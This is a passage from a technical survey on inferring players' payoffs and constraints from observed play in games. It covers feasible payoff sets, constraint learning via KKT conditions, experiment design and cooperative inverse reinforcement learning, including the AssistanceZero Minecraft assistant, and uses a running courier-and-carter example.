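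Knowing an average payoff exactly may be of little use once the opponent changes. The courier's average of −2 for the market, for example, fits many pairs of payoffs. Bergerault and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who makes a softmax response to it. They construct a game in which the leader has seen responses to only one policy. Whichever policy that is, no amount of data guarantees, with probability above one half, that the leader's next policy comes within a fixed distance of the best, so the leader has to vary its policy to learn more.

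### When samples cannot determine the set

So far the observer has known the players' exact policies. When the observer has only a finite record of their play, estimating the feasible set can fail completely. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only two actions.

Suppose the carter always does the same thing, so that only the courier's choice varies, and that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. One courier always goes through the park. In an exact Nash equilibrium, the park must be worth at least as much to him as the market. Another courier goes through the market on one trip in 1,000 and through the park on the rest. A player in an exact equilibrium uses two actions only if they are equally good, so the two roads must be worth exactly the same to him.

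These two couriers produce identical records over 100 trips about 90% of the time, yet their feasible sets are far apart. Barbara and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance between two sets, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The first courier's set includes payoffs of 1 for the park road and −1 for the market road. The nearest member of the second courier's set gives both roads a payoff of 0, so each payoff differs by 1. An observer who wants 95% confidence and cannot exclude a market share of one in 1,000 needs at least 1,600 trips on average. For a share of one in a million, the minimum rises to 1.6 million trips, and no finite number is enough for every possible share.

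The difficulty comes from treating the equilibrium as exact. If a courier crosses the market once in 1,000 trips and the park on the rest, softmax choice at temperature 1 implies that the courier prefers the park by about 6.9 units. The exact model instead treats the courier as indifferent between the two routes because of that one trip through the market.

One way out is to assume that players take each action either never or with at least some probability π_min. If each of the two players has n actions, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε with probability 1 − δ is then, up to logarithmic factors, of order

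log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + [n + log(1/δ)] / ε².

The first term is the time it takes to see which actions the players use, and the second is the time it takes to estimate how often they use them. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better. A simple method does this well by counting the frequencies and returning all payoffs for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. The second term grows with n rather than with the number of joint actions, n², because a one-shot game has no transitions to estimate.

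The other solution is to assume that no player could gain more than a small tolerance α by deviating. If the park is the better road, a courier who crosses the market on a share π of trips loses π times the difference in payoff between the two roads, so the park can be better by up to α/π. With α = 0.1 and one crossing in 1,000 trips, this limit is 100. The payoffs can differ by at most 2, so the rare crossing no longer restricts them. An observer can use this tolerance even if the true play is an exact equilibrium, because the larger set of payoffs it allows still contains the true ones.

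But a small tolerance α requires many rounds of data. When ε is small, the number of rounds is of order [n + log(1/δ)] / (ε²α), so a tolerance ten times smaller takes ten times the data. The extra data is needed for actions whose probability is close to α. With α = 0.01, a courier who crosses on 0.5% of trips may prefer the park by 2 units, while one who crosses on 0.515% may prefer it by at most 1.94. It takes about 220,000 trips to reduce the standard error of the observed share to the difference between these two couriers' shares. A larger α requires less data but allows more payoffs, including some under which the courier's usual road is worse than the alternative by up to α.

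### Zero-sum payoffs

In a zero-sum game, a single payoff table describes both players, so the second player's choices are further evidence about the first player's payoffs. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how far this evidence narrows down the payoffs under softmax play with a known temperature. Players with m and n actions provide m + n − 2 equations. For ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the observer still has to describe the payoffs by a few known features. The weights on d features are unique if and only if d of the equations are independent. If fewer are, the method estimates the set of feasible weights, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

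Take a tennis server and receiver at temperature 1. The server gains θ₁ from serving to the receiver's weaker left side and θ₂ if the receiver leans the wrong way. With p for the share of serves to the left and q for the share of points on which the receiver leans left, the equations are

θ₁ + θ₂(1 − 2q) = ln[p/(1 − p)] and θ₂(2p − 1) = ln[q/(1 − q)].

If p is 62.5% and q is 62.2%, then θ₁ is about 1 and θ₂ is about 2. We could not have separated θ₁ from θ₂ using the server's choices alone.

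Real contests are seldom exactly zero-sum. Suppose a sore knee lowers the receiver's payoff from leaning left by 0.1 units but leaves the server's payoff unchanged. Play shifts to 63.7% and 61.0%, and an observer who still assumes a zero-sum game infers θ₁ = 0.92 and θ₂ = 1.63. The error in θ₂ is 0.37, nearly four times the change in payoff, because the observer divides by 2p − 1. If the server had split 51–49, the same knee would have moved the estimate of θ₂ by 5 units. The rank condition holds in both cases, so satisfying it does not prevent large errors when the assumed structure of the game is slightly wrong.

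Other benefits of the zero-sum assumption are less sensitive to small departures from it. In an exactly zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, so the stag hunt's problem of good and bad equilibria does not arise. If the two players' payoffs for every joint action sum to within δ of zero, a player's payoffs in any two equilibria differ by at most 2δ. The softmax equilibrium of a zero-sum game is unique at any temperature. If both players have the same temperature, it stays unique as long as the absolute value of every payoff sum is less than twice that temperature, because the entropy bonus then outweighs the players' shared interests.

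Knowing the temperature is a strong assumption. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies how to infer it together with the payoffs. Doing so requires something other than observed play to fix the scale of the payoffs.

Under exact Nash play, the zero-sum assumption narrows the feasible set but does not reduce the worst-case amount of data needed. Barbara and colleagues prove the same rates with and without the assumption, and their example with the rare market trip applies in both cases. They estimate the zero-sum set directly, because an observer who estimates the set for general games and then keeps the payoffs that are almost zero-sum may keep far too many.

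### Separable payoffs

Freihaut and Ramponi consider payoffs that are the sum of one term for each player's action, u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). Averaged over the opponent's actions, g adds the same constant to the expected payoff of each of the player's own actions, so softmax play identifies f up to a constant, as in the single-agent case. The player's own choices never reveal g, but in a zero-sum game the opponent's choices do.

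This structure tolerates small errors fairly well. If every payoff in a one-shot game lies within δ of the separable form, the inferred advantage of one action over another is off by at most 4δ, whatever the opponent does and however rare some actions are. But the assumption is drastic, because in a one-shot game with separable payoffs the best action never depends on what anyone else does, which leaves little strategic interaction to infer. For the courier, it would mean that the market's advantage over the park is the same whether or not the other cart is at the market. His payoffs of 1 for an empty market and −3 for a shared one differ from the closest separable form by up to 1 unit, and the inferred advantage of −2 is wrong by 3 units on days when the market is empty.

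## Inferring constraints among interacting agents

A courier and a carter both want to cross a junction at noon. Every day the carter crosses at noon and the courier crosses 10 seconds later. This gap has at least three possible explanations. The courier may have a constraint of his own, such as a slow horse that cannot reach the junction any sooner. Both men may be obeying a by-law that requires 10 seconds between carts. Or there may be no constraint, and the carter drives on because he expects the courier to yield, while the courier waits until the gap feels comfortable.

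### Individual and shared constraints

An *individual* constraint restricts an agent's own states and actions, whatever the others do. A *coupled* constraint, such as a minimum gap, depends on the states or actions of several agents. It is *shared* if all of those agents must obey it. A coupled constraint can also apply to only one agent, for example if the courier's employer requires him to keep 10 seconds behind other carts and the carter has no such rule.

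A *constrained Markov game* extends the constrained Markov decision process to several players. The cost c(s, a) depends on their joint action a, and their joint policy must keep the expected discounted total cost within a cap b. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) defines a constrained Nash equilibrium as a joint policy in which no player can gain by switching to another policy that the constraints permit while the others keep theirs. An observer can therefore draw fewer conclusions about payoffs. If a by-law allows only one cart in the market at a time, the courier's absence on days when the carter is there is no evidence that he dislikes sharing it.

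Shared constraints can also create many equilibria. Suppose each man tries to minimize the square of the number of seconds by which he misses noon, and the by-law requires a gap of 10 seconds. If the carter goes first, he can cross on time and the courier 10 seconds late, or he can cross 3 seconds early and the courier 7 seconds late, or they can divide the 10 seconds in any other way. In each case, neither man can get closer to noon without breaking the by-law.

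### Observers who cannot pool their records

*Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) infers constraints from demonstrations spread over several learners who will not share them, for instance to protect privacy. The learners observe a group of experts but do not take part in the game. They know the transition probabilities but neither the rewards nor the constraints. They assume that each expert's reward and cost are weighted sums of known features, and that the constraint is hard, so b is 0.

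The method has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the learners hold the cost weights fixed. They look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the experts' reward features and their observed total cost. This also produces the reward weights.
2. In the outer loop, they change the cost weights to make the demonstrations more likely under that policy. To do so, they compare how often the experts triggered each cost feature with how often the policy would.

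In both loops, each learner repeatedly averages its estimates with those of other learners and adjusts them using its own data. Suppose one observer saw 20 of the courier's 100 trips, 4 of them through the market, and another saw the other 80, 8 of them through the market. Separately, they would estimate his preference for the park at 1.39 and 2.20 units. These estimates average 1.79, but the estimate from all 100 trips is 1.99. Observers who exchange estimates at every step, and weight their adjustments by the number of trips they saw, reach 1.99 without sharing their trip records. Their messages still depend on those records, and the convergence theorem does not bound how much a neighbour could infer about the records from the messages.

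Liu and Zhu prove that the learners' cost weights converge to each other and approach a stationary point of the likelihood, where small changes bring no improvement. That point may not match the true constraint. The bound on the inner loop's error shrinks as one over the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so halving the bound reached after 100 rounds takes 100 million rounds.

They tested the method on a grid of 81 cells, where three simulated experts moved to their goals around obstacles and each other. Each move failed 20% of the time. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations. The table compares them with a single learner that had all 100, and with two versions of Scobee and Sastry's greedy method, which also had the true rewards. The experts earned a reward of 2,003.

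| Method | False constraints | Missed constraints | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate learners | 0% | 18% | 1–2% | 1,873–1,891 |
| One learner with all the data | 0% | 18% | 1.3% | 1,885 |
| Greedy, path entropy | 18% | 24% | 1% | 1,162 |
| Greedy, causal entropy | 9% | 12% | 5.7% | 1,777 |

Splitting the data did almost no harm to the results. The missed constraints banned moves that the experts would rarely have made anyway. The learned rewards were much less accurate than the behaviour. The distance between the learned and the true reward weights was about 75% of the length of the true weights, compared with 100% for weights of zero. Some of this error may be harmless, because different reward weights can produce the same behaviour.

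In a second test, people steered pairs of simulated drones through a room with obstacles. The method used nine pairs of these flights, divided between two learners. It found every obstacle, with 2.8% false constraints, and the drones it steered reached their doors without a collision 97% of the time.

These experiments measured how well the method finds obstacles, which are individual constraints. The model could also express a minimum gap, because each expert's cost may depend on the joint state, but only if someone includes the gap among the cost features. The model treats the experts as a team that maximises the sum of its members' rewards. With the squared costs above, a team would divide the 10 seconds evenly, for a total cost of 50 instead of 100. An observer who knew the by-law but wrongly assumed teamwork would conclude from the courier's 10-second wait that only the carter's punctuality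 matters.

*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* extends the approach to demonstrations that arrive over time. It estimates the rewards in the outer problem and the constraints in the inner one, and updates both in a single loop.

### Solving every player's optimality conditions together

Self-interested players need a different approach. The KKT conditions, which Zhang and colleagues applied to single robots, also work for games. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) assumes that the observer knows each player's cost function, the dynamics and the form of the constraint, but not the constraint's parameters θ. It also assumes that the demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by making a small permitted change to their own path.

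For each player i, write Jᵢ for his cost, x for the paths of all players, and ∇ᵢ for the slope with respect to player i's own path. His constraint is cᵢ(x, θ) ≤ 0, with multiplier λᵢ. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics and the known constraints, each player has a slope condition:

∇ᵢ Jᵢ(x) + λᵢ ∇ᵢ cᵢ(x, θ) = 0.

As for a single agent, the multiplier is never negative and can be positive only when the constraint is at its limit.

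The observer substitutes the recorded paths into every player's conditions and looks for values of θ and the multipliers that satisfy these conditions in all demonstrations.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the times, in seconds after noon, when the courier and the carter cross the junction. Their costs are t₁² and t₂². Each may have his own minimum gap, θ₁ for the courier and θ₂ for the carter, so the constraints are θ₁ − (t₁ − t₂) ≤ 0 and θ₂ − (t₁ − t₂) ≤ 0. The recorded times are t₁ = 10 and t₂ = 0.

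- For the courier, the slope condition is 2 × 10 − λ₁ = 0, so λ₁ = 20. Since λ₁ is positive, his constraint must be at its limit, and θ₁ = 10.
- For the carter, it is 2 × 0 + λ₂ = 0, so λ₂ = 0. He gives up nothing, and his conditions show only that θ₂ is at most 10.

We therefore cannot tell from this record whether the carter obeys the same rule as the courier. If the carter had crossed 3 seconds early and the courier 7 seconds late, the multipliers would have been 6 and 14, and both limits would have had to be 10.

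For more complicated constraints, a computer has to search for the solution. If the forbidden zone around a cart is a box, the other cart has to stay beyond at least one of the box's sides, and yes-or-no variables record which side or sides. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. With circular zones, the program took 0.03 seconds for 2 simulated robots and 6.24 seconds for 100.

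If several values of θ remain, the observer can keep them all. Zhang and colleagues prove that a plan that is safe under every remaining value is truly safe, and one that is unsafe under every remaining value is truly unsafe, because the true value is always among those that remain. For the carter, a gap of 10 seconds is certainly acceptable, while a gap of 6 seconds may or may not be. They also prove that in games, as with a single agent, no number of demonstrations can reveal a constraint that is always looser than the others.

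The guarantee holds only if the observed play is an exact local equilibrium. When demonstrations are imperfect, the program minimises the error in the slope conditions and may miss the true value. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) notes that the KKT conditions guarantee an equilibrium only if each player's problem is convex in that player's own strategy. For the class of games in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025), if play satisfies the conditions to within ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by a permitted deviation.

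In simulations, Zhang and colleagues recovered the true constraints for several kinds of robots, using demonstrations they had generated so that the unknown constraint was at its limit. In one test, three quadcopters kept a minimum distance from each other. A single-agent method, which treated two of them as moving obstacles with no constraints of their own, could not recover this constraint and wrongly classified the flights as suboptimal. An observer at the junction who assumed that only the courier has to keep a gap would make the same mistake, because a carter who crossed 3 seconds early would seem to be wasting effort.

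They also compared their method with one that treats collision avoidance as a penalty on closeness, with an unknown weight. Over 100 demonstrations, plans based on the inferred penalty broke the distance rule 36% of the time, and plans based on the inferred constraint never did. The comparison gives the constraint method an advantage, since the penalty becomes infinite only at distance zero, so it cannot represent a fixed minimum distance.

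An inferred constraint can fit well even when its assumed form is wrong. In another simulation, the true forbidden zone was an ellipse, but the program modeled it as boxes. It found three boxes that roughly covered the ellipse and satisfied the optimality conditions with zero error.

### Telling the three explanations apart

The third explanation of the gap at the junction is that the courier dislikes close crossings, which is a preference and not a constraint. The KKT method excludes this explanation by assuming that his cost depends only on punctuality, so it attributes his 10-second wait to a constraint. If he does dislike close crossings, the method infers a rule that does not exist. The original record also cannot distinguish a by-law from a slow horse, because either would explain his lateness. It would help to observe the courier alone, and to observe both men after the town gives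 the courier priority.

| Explanation | Courier alone | Both carts, courier has priority |
|---|---|---|
| The courier's horse is slow | Courier 10 seconds late | Carter on time, courier 10 seconds late |
| A by-law requires a 10-second gap | Courier on time | Courier on time, carter 10 seconds late |
| The man without priority waits as long as he likes | Courier on time | Courier on time, carter late by the gap he prefers |

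Watching the courier alone shows whether his lateness is related to the carter. Reversing the priority makes the carter give something up, so the carter's multiplier becomes positive and his own minimum gap becomes visible. If the carter waits only 4 seconds, he is not obeying a 10-second by-law.

If he waits 10 seconds, the by-law is likely, but the two men may just be equally cautious. To tell a constraint from a penalty, the observer can look at days when both are in a hurry. The gap should shrink on those days if the men only prefer it, but not if the by-law requires it.

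### Inferring a teammate's constraint from its safety filter

The inference is easier when the observer knows what an agent had planned to do. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, consider robots that carry furniture together, where one robot knows about an obstacle and the others do not. All of them know the team's planned movement. Each robot passes its part of the plan through a *safety filter*, a program that changes the movement as little as possible to satisfy

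h(next position) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current position),

where h is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of its radius, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may approach the obstacle, but only gradually.

A teammate can work backwards from the change. Suppose the radius is 1 metre and γ is ½, and a robot that planned to move 3 metres forward moves only 2. The filter pushed it straight back, so the obstacle must be straight ahead. Let d be the distance from the new position to the obstacle's centre. The distance before the move was d + 2, and the filter stops as soon as the condition holds with equality, so

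d² − 1 = ½[(d + 2)² − 1].

The solutions are 5 and −1, and only the positive one puts the obstacle ahead, so its centre is 5 metres away. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for such obstacles, a single observation determines the position uniquely if the filter changed the plan and the robot can move in enough directions. The teammate must already know the obstacle's shape and size and the value of γ.

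The gradual rule gives teammates an early warning, whereas a simple ban on entering the circle would not change the robot's path until it reached the edge. In 100 simulated trials with two robots, the method found 90% of the obstacles under the gradual rule, with an average of 0.1 collisions per trial. Under the simple ban, it found 19%, with 5.6 collisions per trial. A more direct method, which searches for the obstacle position that best reproduces the filtered movement, found 80% under the gradual rule but also inferred 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per trial.

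Shared constraints bring the ambiguity back. If the robots must also stay within a certain distance of each other, a robot may slow down because of an obstacle only it knows about, because its partner is falling behind, or both. In two dimensions, this leaves three equations for four unknowns: the obstacle's two coordinates and how strongly each of the two constraints affects the robot's motion. Nguyen and colleagues choose a solution close to an initial guess. They prove that their solver converges, but not that it converges to the obstacle's true position. In their simulations, it did so from most starting points.

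To limit the confusion, the robots take turns. At each step, one robot acts on its private knowledge, while the others act only on constraints that everyone knows. The robot taking its turn also keeps an extra margin equal to the greatest distance allowed between teammates. If the obstacle's radius is 1 metre and teammates stay within 2.5 metres of each other, this robot stays at least 3.5 metres from the obstacle's centre. The others are then at least 1 metre from the centre, even before they have inferred anything.

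Two four-legged robots joined by a rope used the method to get around an obstacle and through a gap between walls, although only the rear robot knew the layout at first. Each robot received the other's filtered action directly instead of estimating it from movement. The courier receives no such information from the carter and does not know what the carter had planned.

### A small literature with few proofs

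Little research covers constraints among interacting agents. Of the 18 entries in the table of ICRL methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, four involve several agents. Two of these, one by Lindner and colleagues and one by Kim and colleagues, combine demonstrations from agents that act separately. Only one, by Liu and Zhu, models a game. Game-theoretic methods usually focus on costs, but Zhang and colleagues name two earlier exceptions. One chooses among a finite list of candidate costs and constraints, and the other returns a probability distribution over them.

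The potential-shaping theorem describes all the reward functions that fit the same behaviour of a single softmax agent. None of the works above gives an equivalent result for games, which would describe all the combinations of rewards, individual constraints and shared constraints that fit the same play. They also do not establish how many demonstrations an observer needs when the players are noisy.

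All three main methods assume hard constraints, so inferring shared caps also remains an open problem. Suppose the courier crosses the market on 10 trips in 100 and the carter on 2. They may have separate caps, or they may have agreed to split a shared allowance of 12 unevenly. The forecasts differ if the carter leaves town, because the courier could then cross on 12 trips under a shared allowance but not under a separate cap.

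## Choosing what to observe, and being taught

Watching the courier after the carter leaves town would show whether the two share an allowance of market trips. Instead of waiting for such a change, an observer can change the conditions on purpose or rely on an agent who knows that someone is learning from him.

### A second environment

The courier's trips don't show whether he dislikes the left turn or the market. Let t be how much he prefers the right turn to the left, and m how much he prefers the park to the market. In the old town the left turn leads to the market, so at temperature 1 and without discounting, his 88–12 split shows only that t + m = 2. Once the two turns swap destinations, the log-odds of a left turn are m − t.

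If he then turns left on 88% of trips, he dislikes only the market, and if he does so on 12%, he dislikes only the turn. An even split would mean he dislikes each by 1 unit. With 100 trips in each town, the standard error of m is about 0.2.

In any one environment, the rewards that fit a softmax agent differ by potential shaping. Observing the agent in a second environment, with different transition probabilities, a different discount factor or both, can narrow the set, because the true reward has to fit in both. Cao and colleagues prove that the two environments determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change that counts as potential shaping in both.

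Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that an observer can check. Two experts with the same reward and temperature, in environments 1 and 2, must satisfy

σ ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = σ ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

for every state and action, because both sides equal r(s, a). With n states and k actions, that is nk linear equations for 2n unknown state values. One degree of freedom always remains, since adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. The reward is therefore identified up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. A town with 20 states and two actions gives 40 equations, of which 39 must be independent. A third expert adds 40 equations and 20 unknowns, and the requirement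 becomes 59.

Observing people who differ in patience can help identify their preferences, just as observing them on different maps can. A courier with a discount factor of 0.9 who minds only the market must dislike it by about 2.2 units to produce the 88–12 split. A colleague with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5 would have a gap of 1.1 between the values of the two routes and take the park on 75% of trips. If both men minded only the turn, the colleague would still take the park on 88% of trips.

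Observing one agent with a deadline can also replace observing several experts. The agent's last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and a final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can infer the immediate reward, up to a constant, from how the agent's behaviour changes over time, provided that the reward function stays the same and the observer knows the final reward.

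Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts when the environment has an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A courier who gains 5 units on every dry day, whatever he does, behaves exactly like one who doesn't. The stage of the courier's trip is another such variable, so the swapped map reveals the difference in reward between the market and the park but not the level of either. This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which a reward inferred from two environments produces the right policy in a third, even if the reward itself is not identified.

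Even independent equations may be nearly useless if the environments are too similar. Suppose that, instead of swapping the turns, the town builds a confusing junction that sends the courier to the wrong place on 5% of trips. His choices there reveal t + 0.9m. To find m, the observer has to multiply the difference between the two towns' estimates by ten, which raises the standard error to more than 4 units for the same number of trips. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to estimation error. The method also assumes that the agent's tastes do not change between environments.

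### Designing the environments

A psychologist who studies a mouse can rebuild its maze. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much such an experimenter can learn about a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. Without softmax noise, changing the unit or the zero point of the reward never changes the agent's behaviour, so no experiment can determine them. All the other ambiguity can be removed by an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities:

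1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is better. One environment tests every pair at once, so each round halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same search finds the worst state.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble between the best and the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

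The gamble measures utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern described. With 1,024 states, it takes ten environments to identify the best state and another ten to identify the worst. Seven more measure the utility of every other state to within 1% of the difference between the best and the worst, so 27 environments are enough.

Real experimenters have less power and may only be able to choose from a fixed list of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. If V is an upper bound on the initial volume, the rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of what the best plan with n environments guarantees.

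They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 units, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. An agent that can easily reach the 10-unit square reveals little about the 1-unit squares. Even their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 units on the worst square. Adding walls can put the 10-unit square so far away that the agent goes to a 1-unit square instead, and the distance at which it switches shows how the two values compare.

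### Probing the other player in a game

In a Stackelberg game, where a follower responds to a leader's policy, the leader can change the follower's environment only by changing its own policy. Suppose the leader plays a₁ and a₂ equally often, and the follower chooses between b₁ and b₂ by softmax at temperature 1. Follower 1 prefers b₁ by 2 units against a₁ and b₂ by 2 units against a₂. Follower 2 is always indifferent. Follower 1's preferences average to zero, so both followers choose b₁ and b₂ with equal probability, and the leader cannot tell them apart under this policy, however many rounds it observes.

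If the leader plays only a₁, follower 1 chooses b₁ in 88% of rounds and follower 2 still chooses it in 50%. Seeing b₁ in nine of ten rounds is then about 39 times as likely with follower 1 as with follower 2.

The ambiguity can reduce what the leader earns. Suppose follower 3's preferences are the reverse of follower 1's, and the leader earns 1 unit whenever the follower picks b₁. The leader should always play a₁ against follower 1 and always a₂ against follower 3, and would earn 0.88 per round in either case. If it has seen only responses to the even mixture, it cannot tell which follower it faces. Whatever it plays next earns at most 0.5 per round against one of the two, at least 0.38 less than it could have earned.

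Bergerault and colleagues measure success by this shortfall and call a reward strategically identifiable if the data allow the leader to make the shortfall small. The inferred reward may then be wrong in ways that do not affect the leader's decision. Their impossibility result for a leader who keeps to one policy follows from the same averaging. Playing only a₁ from the start would not have solved the leader's problem in general, because the leader would have learned nothing about preferences against a₂.

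Their algorithm varies the leader's policy deliberately. It assumes that the follower's payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features and that the leader knows the follower's temperature. After a warm-up phase with a mixture of policies computed in advance, each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood from all the responses so far.
2. Choose the policy whose response should be most informative about the weights, compared with the information already collected.
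3. Play that policy and record the response.

In the two-action game, a leader who had played the even mixture many times would know the sum of the follower's two preferences but not their difference. The second step would therefore select a₁ alone or a₂ alone.

After K rounds, the shortfall is at most of order d/√K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games no algorithm can do better on average than order √(d/K). Both bounds shrink as 1/√K, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

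The guarantee requires a warm-up that can be very long. Its length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's payoffs relative to the temperature, because a follower who nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly he prefers it. If payoffs can reach five times the temperature, the exponential factor alone is about 22,000. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up, but the theorem does not cover that case.

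Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated wildlife reserve, where a ranger chooses patrols and poachers respond. They compared it with a ranger who picks a new random patrol policy each round, one who keeps the same random policy throughout, and methods that learn from play at a known equilibrium. Over 50 runs, the ranger using the algorithm did about as well as the best alternative or better. The simulated poachers responded as the theory assumes. Because the algorithm aims only at a good final policy, a real ranger might have to try patrols that are informative but poor at stopping poachers. Games that unfold over several states remain an open problem.

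### Asking for demonstrations that test a constraint

An observer who suspects that a courier is banned from the market learns nothing from deliveries at the other end of town. The observer should instead ask the courier to deliver between two houses on opposite sides of the market. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate such requests for robots. They assume that the demonstrator takes a locally shortest path that obeys the constraint. Wherever the path bends around something, the KKT conditions then give a point on the constraint's boundary and the direction the boundary faces there.

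The program fits a Gaussian process to these points, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every location and how uncertain each estimate is. It then draws several possible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. For each of these uncertain points, it looks for a start and a goal that are probably safe and lie on either side, so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies these paths without having to break the constraint, and the program uses them to update the model.

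The table shows how often the inferred constraint misclassified a location as safe or unsafe, compared with a method that picks starts and goals at random.

| Simulated robot | Active requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle shape | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Wheeled robot, second shape | 0% | 0.9% |
| Wheeled robot, third shape | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | 0.8% | 5.8% |

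The method also did better than random requests on a real robot arm with seven joints. A computer generated all the demonstrations by minimising path length, so these tests do not show how well the method works with demonstrations from people, who often take a path that is good enough rather than the shortest.

### Demonstrators who teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may behave differently to help it. Cooperative IRL, also called an assistance game, models this by giving the robot the same reward as the human, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is her action and a_R the robot's. Only the human knows θ, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as she acts. Because they share the reward, a robot that infers she wants coffee will make her some rather than get coffee for itself.

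*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ. Finding that pair is equivalent to solving a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, which is still hard but exponentially easier than the general problem of cooperation between two agents with private information. The solution assumes that the person and the robot can agree beforehand on how to behave, which they may fail to do in practice.

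The paper uses an example with paperclips and staples to show that expert performance is not always the best way to teach. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

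Making one of each is best when 1 + 50 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A pure expert would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. A robot that mistakes teaching for expert performance therefore has a misspecified model of the human's behaviour, even though she is doing her best to help.

The original experiment extended this to a simulated robot on a grid, where rewards depended on the distance to 3 or 10 landmarks. During the first half of each run, the human steered while the robot inferred her reward by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

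θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's feature total, φ_θ the total the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η the weight given to teaching. In one example, this path visited both of the good areas. Over 500 random rewards, the robot lost less reward after teaching than after expert demonstrations, and its estimates of θ were more accurate.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. If it expected pure noise, it learned nothing from the path it was shown, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that would lead to the same path. No people took part, and the teacher was a program that knew the robot's learning method, which most human teachers would not know.

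### An assistant for building houses

For years researchers solved assistance games only in small settings, with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan. Both gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

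The team first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places blocks wrongly and loses points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the human's next actions and the reward for each possible move, and a tree search uses these predictions to look ahead and choose a move.

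The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs with houses the assistants had not seen in training. A program trained to imitate people played the human.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. For example, when it had built walls too high and a player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

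This is good evidence that an assistant can act sensibly under uncertainty about a very large set of goals. The task is easier than most because the game has a collection of existing houses that provides a realistic prior, and success can be measured exactly. The assistant learns to respond to one model of the human, so errors in that model affect its help. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the most useful human models combined imitation with planning.

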